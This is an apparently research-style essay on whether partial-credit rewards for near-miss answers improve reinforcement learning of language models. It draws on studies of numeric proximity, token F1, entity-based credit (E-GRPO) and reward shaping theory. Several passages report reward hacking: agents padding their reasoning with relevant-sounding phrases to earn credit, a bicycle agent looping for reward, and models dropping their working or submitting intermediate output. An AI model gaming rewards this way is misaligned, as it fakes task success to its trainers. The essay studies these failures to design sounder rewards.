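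Graded credit can add little to a reward for exact answers. In *High-Resolution Visual Reasoning via Multi-Turn Grounding-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model points to each object in an image before giving the total. One version was rewarded only for the correct total, and it scored 81.0 on one counting test and 35.0 on another. A second version also earned credit for the share of its points that matched real objects, and it scored 81.9 and 34.9. The model had learned to point accurately from the all-or-nothing reward alone. The graded credit was based on matched objects rather than numeric distance, but it likewise provided feedback when the total was wrong.

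Results on other tasks mostly favour graded rewards. *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) found that replacing a continuous reward with a binary one lowered results on every benchmark for models that rate computer-generated images. The drop was smaller when the model chose between two images, where only three answers are possible and a continuous reward has less to distinguish. In *GeoVista* (2025), an agent searches the web to work out where a photo was taken. It scored lower and made fewer tool calls when it was rewarded only for naming the correct city than when the reward also used the broader levels of the location labels. The multi-level reward counts correct levels, much like matched items in a list, and doesn't measure distance in kilometres.

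The chart experiments do not show whether the quadratic reward works better than a binary one, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a version with a binary reward. After an initial round of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with the quadratic reward raised the share of readings within 2% from 50.2% to 60.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 61.9% to 66.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They had also chosen 3,400 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so with a binary reward the model would often have had both successes and failures to learn from.

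The choice of test can also decide which reward looks better. The crowd-counting results are average errors, which a model can reduce by avoiding large mistakes without getting more counts exactly right. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports a case where the two measures favor different methods. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, counted objects directly, it was exactly right 25.2% of the time, with an average error of 3.8. When it first listed a point for each object, it was exactly right 41.3% of the time, but its average error rose to 7.2. Rewarding exact matches would encourage this model to list the points, while rewarding low absolute error would encourage it to answer directly.

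## When a closer answer reflects better reasoning

Any reward for closeness relies on the assumption that a nearly right answer comes from nearly right work. This needs to hold among wrong answers to the same question, because exact match already separates right answers from wrong ones, and GRPO compares only attempts at one question. Partial credit adds information if the closer of two wrong answers usually comes from the better attempt, but otherwise it adds noise or pushes the policy toward worse behavior.

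### Two measures of progress

One way to measure an attempt's progress is to count how many of the necessary steps it got right. Another is to fix its first mistake, let the policy continue from there, and see how often it reaches the right answer.

*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) formally defines a correct step in a way that suits the first measure. It assumes that each step has an ideal version, and counts a step as correct if it is within a distance $\tau$ of that version. A whole response is correct only if all its steps are, but the share of correct steps would measure partial progress. However, many questions have several good solutions, and a step from one can look wrong when compared with the ideal step from another.

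Some mistakes in written reasoning also don't matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 attempts that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in exploratory work or the model later repaired it. In seven, it was in a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. The other two lacked a valid argument for the answer. A count of correct steps should therefore include only the steps the answer depends on.

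The two measures can disagree. Suppose an agent identifies the wrong person in its first step, then correctly looks up that person's birthplace and its population. None of these facts help answer the question, so the agent scores 0 on correct steps. But it would probably succeed if someone corrected the name, so it scores well on the second measure.

### Closer answers from worse attempts

One correct way to solve 17 × 24 + 9 is to compute 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, add them to get 408, and add 9 to get 417. The table lists four wrong answers and the partial credit CADENCE's distance formula would give each.

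| Answer | How the attempt reached it | Steps to fix | Error | CADENCE's $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | guessed, with no working | 4 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 399 | subtracted 9 instead of adding it | 1 | 18 | 0.96 |
| 317 | lost a carry in 340 + 68 | 1 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 4170 | did everything right, then typed an extra zero | 1 | 3,753 | 0.10 |

The blind guess is the closest answer. If these four attempts formed a GRPO group with $p$ as the reward, the guess would get an advantage of +0.77, and the attempt with the sign slip would get +0.67. The attempt that did all the arithmetic correctly would get −1.70.

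Word overlap can fail in the same way on a search question. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, give the example of a question that asks who directed a 1997 film whose star later won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. The star is Leonardo DiCaprio, the film is *Titanic* and the answer is James Cameron. Suppose one agent identifies both the actor and the film but names the producer, Jon Landau, and so gets a token F1 of 0. Another agent wrongly settles on Sylvester Stallone, finds that he starred in *Cop Land* in 1997, and names its director, James Mangold. That answer scores 0.50 because Mangold and Cameron share a first name.

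One of their recorded rollouts shows half of this problem. The question describes a naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral and later proposed an international research effort. The reference answer is Karl Weyprecht. The agent found the right expedition and ship but answered with the expedition's other leader, Julius von Payer. The two names have no words in common, so token F1 would score this attempt no higher than one that found nothing.

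The same wrong answer can come from attempts of very different quality. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a model that had to write reasoning ending in a particular wrong answer. In one case, it correctly derived 18, then added an unjustified step that changed the result to 36. A student who misunderstood the problem from the start might also answer 36. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives both attempts the same score, whatever its formula.

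### Where closeness should follow progress

The assumption is more reasonable when an answer's error is the sum of many small ones. Suppose an agent estimates the length of a route by adding several readings from a map, and each misreading adds an independent, normally distributed error of the same typical size. After $k$ misreadings, the typical total error is proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. If one attempt has $k_1$ misreadings and another has a larger number, $k_2$, the more careful attempt gives the closer answer with probability

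$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{k_2}{k_1}}$$

An attempt with one misreading gives a closer answer than an attempt with four 70% of the time, and a closer answer than an attempt with nine 80% of the time. So the closer answer usually comes from the better attempt here, but often it doesn't, even under favourable assumptions.

Rewarding closeness should work better when the agent finds each part of the answer separately. If an agent has to find the founding dates of 40 companies and each date requires its own search, the number of correct dates equals the number of successful searches, so answer-level F1 comes close to measuring progress directly.

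Getting more parts of an answer right reflects better reasoning only if the parts are separate pieces of work. In the WebLeaper task that starts from an unnamed prizewinner, an agent has to identify William Golding before it can look for other British authors. If it settles on an Irish author instead, it may do every later search correctly and still list no correct names. Conversely, an agent that copies a 40-row table from one web page gets 40 items right after a single successful search.

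### Which added rewards are safe

Reinforcement learning researchers studied extra rewards for progress long before language models. In one experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving toward a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be a number for how promising a situation $s$ is. Each time the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

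$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

on top of its ordinary reward, where $\gamma$ is a factor, at most 1, that discounts later rewards. Moving closer to the goal earns a bonus and moving away costs one, so riding in circles gains nothing. They proved that adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change it, unless one assumes more about the task.

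The proof needs an extra condition when attempts come to an end, as every rollout does. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the bonuses over an attempt that ends in situation $s_N$. Nearly all of them cancel, and the total reward changes from $U$ to

$$U_\Phi=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting situation $s_0$ is the same whatever the agent does, so $\Phi(s_0)$ can't affect which policy is best. But $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the agent ends up, so it can. In an example by Grześ, one ending has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With little discounting, the agent learns to prefer the second. Setting the potential to 0 at every ending guarantees that the potential doesn't change which policy is best.

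Token F1 and numeric proximity rewards are bonuses that depend on the final answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Setting the final potential to 0 would restore the guarantee, but the total would then be the original reward minus $\Phi(s_0)$, and $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every attempt at a question. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so this constant would cancel and the bonus would have no effect. The same is true of any algorithm that gives each rollout a single score: a closeness bonus of this form either loses the guarantee or doesn't change training. An algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps can still benefit, and Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance or subgoals can greatly reduce learning time.

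Without the guarantee, the best policy may change, but it doesn't have to. A policy that could always find the exact answer would still do best by giving it, because a perfect match earns the most under either rule. The best policy can change when the agent is uncertain, as in the earlier example where "March 1750" had a higher expected F1 than the most likely full date. The theorem also doesn't address whether closer answers come from better attempts.

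### Correlating score with distance

A tool from another field comes nearer to that question. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, often strings of 0s and 1s, and produce new candidates by altering and combining the ones that score best. Jones and Forrest (1995), in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed predicting whether this will work by checking if candidates with higher scores are closer to the best solution. For scores $f_i$ and distances $d_i$, the measure is the ordinary correlation

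$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(f,d)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_d}$$

Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues give the usual interpretation in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*. A value of −0.15 or lower suggests an easy problem, because scores rise as candidates approach the solution. A value of 0.15 or higher suggests a misleading problem, and values in between suggest a difficult problem. Jones chose these thresholds by experiment.

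The same calculation works for wrong answers, with the closeness reward as the score and the work needed to repair the attempt as the distance. For the four answers to 17 × 24 + 9, measuring distance in steps to fix gives a $\rho$ of +0.44, which would make the reward misleading. Four hand-picked answers are not evidence about real attempts, but a developer could calculate $\rho$ from hundreds of sampled ones.

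Whether a closer answer reflects better reasoning depends on how the developer measures distance. In *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, Altenberg (1997) built a problem in which a string's score had no visible relation to the number of bits that differed from the best string. By that measure, the problem should have been hard. Yet a genetic algorithm that only cut pairs of strings and swapped their ends found the best 50-bit string in 41% of runs, after testing about a billionth of the possible strings. When Altenberg measured distance in those cuts and swaps instead, the score did track it.

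For a language model, this favours the second measure of progress, which uses the policy's own chance of completing the task. A mistake that looks small to a person may be harder for the policy to avoid than one that looks serious.

Galván-López and colleagues discuss a related property, locality, which means that small changes to a solution cause small changes in its result. Low locality makes an otherwise easy search more like a random one. Arithmetic has low locality. In the table, the wrong sign and the extra zero each change one character, but they move the answer by 18 and 3,753. None of this work involved language models, and the threshold of 0.15 may not suit them. Training a language model also changes its behaviour on many questions at once, whereas a genetic algorithm searches for the solution to a single problem.

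### Rewarding the facts found along the way

Zhao and colleagues rewarded the agent's progress in its search rather than the closeness of its answer. Their training questions come from a program that starts with a simple question and repeatedly replaces a name with a description. In "Who was the director of *Titanic*?", the film's title becomes "the 1997 film starring Leonardo", and "Leonardo" then becomes "the winner of an award". Developers normally throw away the replaced names, but Zhao and colleagues kept them as a list of entities that a good search should uncover. They measured progress as the share of these names that appeared word for word in the agent's written thoughts.

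They first checked whether this share was related to success, using eight attempts per question from a 7-billion-parameter agent. The right attempts named more entities than the wrong ones on 1,939 questions, and fewer on 487. This compares right attempts with wrong ones, so it doesn't establish that the entity count ranks wrong attempts correctly. But the wrong attempts did vary a lot, with many naming no entities and others naming half or more of what the best attempt at the question named.

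Their method, E-GRPO, turns the share into partial credit. Let $\hat\gamma$ be an attempt's share of entities divided by the highest share in its group. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{right}\\ \alpha\,\hat\gamma & \text{wrong}\\ 0 & \text{malformed or too long}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha=0.3$. In the *Titanic* example, an agent that named DiCaprio but not the film would earn 0.15 if another attempt had named both. The Payer attempt named two of the three stored entities, so it would earn 0.20 in a group with an attempt that named all three.

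| Benchmark (accuracy) | 7B, GRPO | 7B, E-GRPO | 30B, GRPO | 30B, E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0% | 36.9% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| BrowseComp | 6.3% | 9.3% | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5% | 18.1% | 25.7% | 26.4% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7% | 42.0% | 45.3% | 46.7% |

E-GRPO did better in every comparison in the table, and the 30-billion-parameter agent also used fewer tool calls during training. Some of the gains are tiny, though. The larger agent gained 0.9 points on GAIA, which is about one question in the 103-question version used. On seven simpler question-answering datasets, E-GRPO raised the smaller agent's average from 61.4% to 64.2%.

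The size of the partial credit mattered. Over the four benchmarks in the table, the smaller agent averaged 24.4% with no partial credit ($\alpha = 0$), 25.5% with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 26.6% at 0.3 and 23.4% at 0.5. It did worse at the highest setting than with no partial credit, even though a wrong answer could earn at most half as much as a right one.

The results also depended on how the program counted entities. When it also searched the retrieved pages, many failed attempts got high scores, because a useful name often appeared in a search result that the agent then ignored. When a language model did the matching, the agent padded its thoughts with relevant-sounding phrases to earn undeserved credit. Matching exact strings in the agent's own thoughts avoided both problems. This method still has no precision term, so an agent could in principle name many candidates in its thoughts without penalty,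 much as cover exact match lets it list many answers.

These gains support the idea that some wrong attempts deserve more credit than others, but they are not evidence for token F1, which would give 0 to many of the attempts that E-GRPO rewards. E-GRPO also applies a single advantage to the whole rollout. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one attempt names any entity, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.6, and the update reinforces its wrong answer along with its good search.

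Progress toward a subgoal can also stop predicting success once training rewards it. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a reward of 1 whenever the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. At first, both retrieval and exact-match scores improved. After about 50 steps, the exact-match score fell abruptly, although retrieval kept improving. A 3-billion-parameter agent switched to an exact-match reward before the fall averaged 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for one trained on exact match alone. Agents that switched later needed much more training to recover. E-GRPO limits this risk by always rewarding a right answer more than any wrong one.

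### Partial credit for a sequence of choices

In some math problems, a program can check more than the final number. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two such problems. In activity scheduling, the model must choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap. In the other task, it must find a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest series of rising values in their original order. Each problem has only one best solution, and the model reports both the chosen items and how many there are.

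The study compared rewards for the right number of activities, for the exact sequence, and for a partly correct sequence. The partial reward is the share of the correct sequence that the answer matches before its first mistake, minus 0.1 if the length is wrong. If the best schedule is activities 5, 2 and 4, then "5, 2, 3" scores 0.67 and "5, 4" scores 0.23. "2, 4" scores 0 because its first choice is wrong, although both activities belong in the schedule.

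The table gives the results for activity scheduling, where the model's answer is the most common one among 256 samples.

| Training reward | Right count | Right sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24% | 0.4% |
| Count only | 68% | 34% |
| Exact sequence | 74% | 72% |
| Partial sequence | 75% | 71% |

Rewarding the correct sequence helped much more than rewarding the correct count, but giving partial credit for the sequence added no further benefit. This is surprising because the task seems ideal for partial credit. The standard method sorts activities by finishing time and repeatedly takes the next one that fits, so each correct choice at the start of the sequence is a correct step. The exact-sequence reward worked as well as partial credit even though the untrained model found the right sequence within 256 tries on only 14% of test problems.

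On increasing subsequences, the partial reward led to the correct count more often (70% against 63%) but the correct sequence slightly less often (40% against 42%). Getting the first items right is a poorer sign of progress here, because the usual method fills in a table of lengths and then recovers the sequence from its end.

The count-only reward had a worse effect on this task. The model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short answers. Its counts improved while its sequences stayed poor, so even a correct count was weak evidence that it had found the subsequence. Rewarding nearly correct counts would rely on even weaker evidence, because the lists have at most 16 numbers and a plausible guess is rarely far off.

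Alam and Rastogi also found that a simple statistical model predicted the trained models' counts from features of the list, such as its length and its longest unbroken rise. It explained 74% of the variation in the count-only model's answers and none of the variation in the untrained model's. They interpret this as a sign that the trained models use shortcuts. But the features include rough estimates of the subsequence's length, so the same features would probably predict a perfect solver's answers fairly well too.

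When the only reward was for correctly sorting the activities, the first step of the task, accuracy fell to almost 0% because the model submitted the sorted list as its answer. The model recovered if training switched to the count reward after 10 updates, but not after 30. Models trained on whole sequences wrote a correctly sorted list only about 2% of the time, yet often chose the right schedule. Their written steps evidently didn't determine their answers, which complicates any measure of progress based on written steps.

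### What wrong numbers look like

When comparing models, closer answers can reflect greater skill. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) showed that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models often improved smoothly when scored by closeness. For example, suppose a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, independently of the others. If that chance rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 59%. Counting correct digits therefore shows improvement long before exact match does.

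This holds on average, but not necessarily for single attempts. In the same calculation, the same model working in the same way can produce a wrong answer with four correct digits or one with a single correct digit, and the difference is luck. Rewarding the closer answer could still help, since the update would reinforce four right digits and one wrong one. That benefit comes from the answer having parts that can be counted, and doesn't require any difference in reasoning.

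No published study appears to have compared wrong answers to the same question and measured whether the closer ones came from better attempts. The nearest evidence is about patterns in arithmetic errors, mostly in small or older models. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. If the correct answer is 417, raising one digit by one gives 418, 427 or 517, and CADENCE's $p$ falls to 0.998, 0.977 or 0.81 depending only on which digit is wrong.

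In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. In small Qwen models, wrong digits at the low end of the answer were usually still correctly odd or even, while wrong digits at the high end were more often off by one carry. A single missed carry near the front of a number can make the answer further off than several wrong digits at the end.

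Sometimes an answer is close because of how the model reads and writes numbers. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found one kind of addition problem on which a model always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, because of how the software divides numbers into tokens. All of these answers were within 1% of the true sum.

Word problems produce few near misses. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) sorted a conventionally trained model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by the size of the error and counted 32 near misses and 331 catastrophic errors. A numeric proximity reward would give little credit to most of these wrong answers, whether or not the near misses came from better reasoning.

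Near misses may also be harder for a model to correct by itself. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) gave a model 50 inventory problems with only wrong answers to choose from. The model rejected the wrong numbers 20% of the time when they were within 5 of the correct answer and 88% of the time when they were about 200 away. A true-or-false format gave a similar result, but in a third format the model rejected distant numbers slightly less often than near ones.

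### How to measure it directly

An experimenter could test the assumption without training a model. Arithmetic word problems generated by a program would suit the test, because the program can record every intermediate value.

1. Sample 64 attempts at each of 100 problems from one policy, and keep the wrong ones that give a readable number.
2. Score each answer for closeness.
3. Find the attempt's first mistake, replace that step with the correct one, and let the policy finish the problem 16 times. The share of right answers is the attempt's progress.
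4. Take pairs of wrong attempts at the same problem that differ in closeness, and count how often the closer answer has the higher progress. If closeness carries no information, this should happen about half the time, leaving out ties in progress.

The experimenter should leave out unreadable answers, because otherwise any reward for producing a number would look like a reward for closeness. The experimenter should also have the policy answer without any working. If those guesses are about as close as the wrong answers from full attempts, closeness mostly reflects a sense of how large the answer should be rather than better reasoning.

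A program should locate the mistakes where possible. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that language models often misplace the first wrong step in a student's solution, and that whether they place it too early or too late depends on the kind of error. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the mistake much later than it occurred. Using them as graders would make such attempts seem to get further before going wrong than they did.

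Zhao and colleagues already have part of the data for search agents, with eight attempts at each of thousands of questions and a count of the entities each attempt found. Computing the token F1 of the final answers would show whether wrong answers that share words with the reference come from attempts that found more of the entities. Many wrong names would score 0, so the comparison might need more attempts per question to find enough pairs of wrong answers with different scores.

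If the test finds that closeness is related to progress, the experimenter should repeat it on checkpoints from a training run that rewards closeness. In the agents trained by Wang and colleagues, the link between good retrieval and right answers disappeared within a few hundred steps, and the link between closeness and progress could disappear in the same way when a policy is rewarded for near misses.
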